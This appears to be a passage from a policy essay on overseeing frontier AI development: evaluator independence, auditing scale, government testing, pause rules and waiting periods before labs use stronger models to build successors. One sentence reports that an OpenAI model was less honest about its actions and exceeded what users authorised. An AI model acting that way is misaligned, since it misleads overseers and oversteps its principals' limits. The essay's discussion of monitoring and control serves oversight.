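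Evaluators might also become too close to the company. Anthropic chooses who gets access, and an evaluator who annoys it may worry about not being invited back. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists economic and operational independence among Anthropic's four conditions for evaluators, along with expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The METR team also works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These rules help, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication and disclose limits on access. A government body that assigned evaluators to companies would address the problem more directly.

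Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab, according to Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at a time working on its main internal platform, or 5,000 for each evaluator. Six people can still check a log of checkpoints and rerun some of the tests, which is a much smaller job than auditing the company.

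A legal mandate could solve the problem of invitations, but a regulator that can demand tests but has published no standard for passing them can only delay releases. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author worked on AI policy in the White House, describes what happened in mid-2026 after a US executive order set up supposedly voluntary testing. The government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. The author says nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get permission, and that the officials in charge had hardly any experience of frontier AI.

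### Whether anyone could decide in time

Measurements are useful only if someone can act on them before they are out of date. METR published its study of Anthropic 85 days after METR staff started work there. At the rate METR measured, the company's models would have gained nearly 7 points in that time. Legislation is slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

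People can decide much faster when they have agreed beforehand on what to do. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A similar rule for capability could set in advance the score that would stop a run. The person on duty would then have to check the measurement, but not decide how much risk society should accept.

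Companies can also act quickly on their own findings. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. But embedded evaluators at Anthropic can't stop a training run, although they can publish a warning. Amodei's principles for legislation would let authorities use a clear procedure to block a model's release, internal use or further training.

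To give people more time, he also proposes making companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day trial still allows security and safety work with models it has cleared for internal use. Two weeks is long enough to test a finished model but too short to measure a change in the rate of progress. Sixty to 90 days would be long enough for a careful assessment, though METR's study would only just have fitted within that period.

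Amodei's speed limit would automatically become stricter as AI took over more of the research, because the same delay would set a company back further. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, a company that has to use the old one for another 90 days falls 15 days behind. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company falls 45 days behind.

Critics consider this far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think it would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate". A ban would need monitoring too, because governments would have to define the forbidden level of capability and detect it in models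 that companies haven't released.

Anthropic's 14-day wait would also never start for a model like OpenBrain's Agent-2, because the wait is counted from the end of training and Agent-2 never finishes training. A company could instead agree not to use a checkpoint for research on its successors until it was 60 days old. Staff could keep updating the model every day, while the researchers always worked with the version from two months earlier. Evaluators could enforce this with the dates in the logbook.
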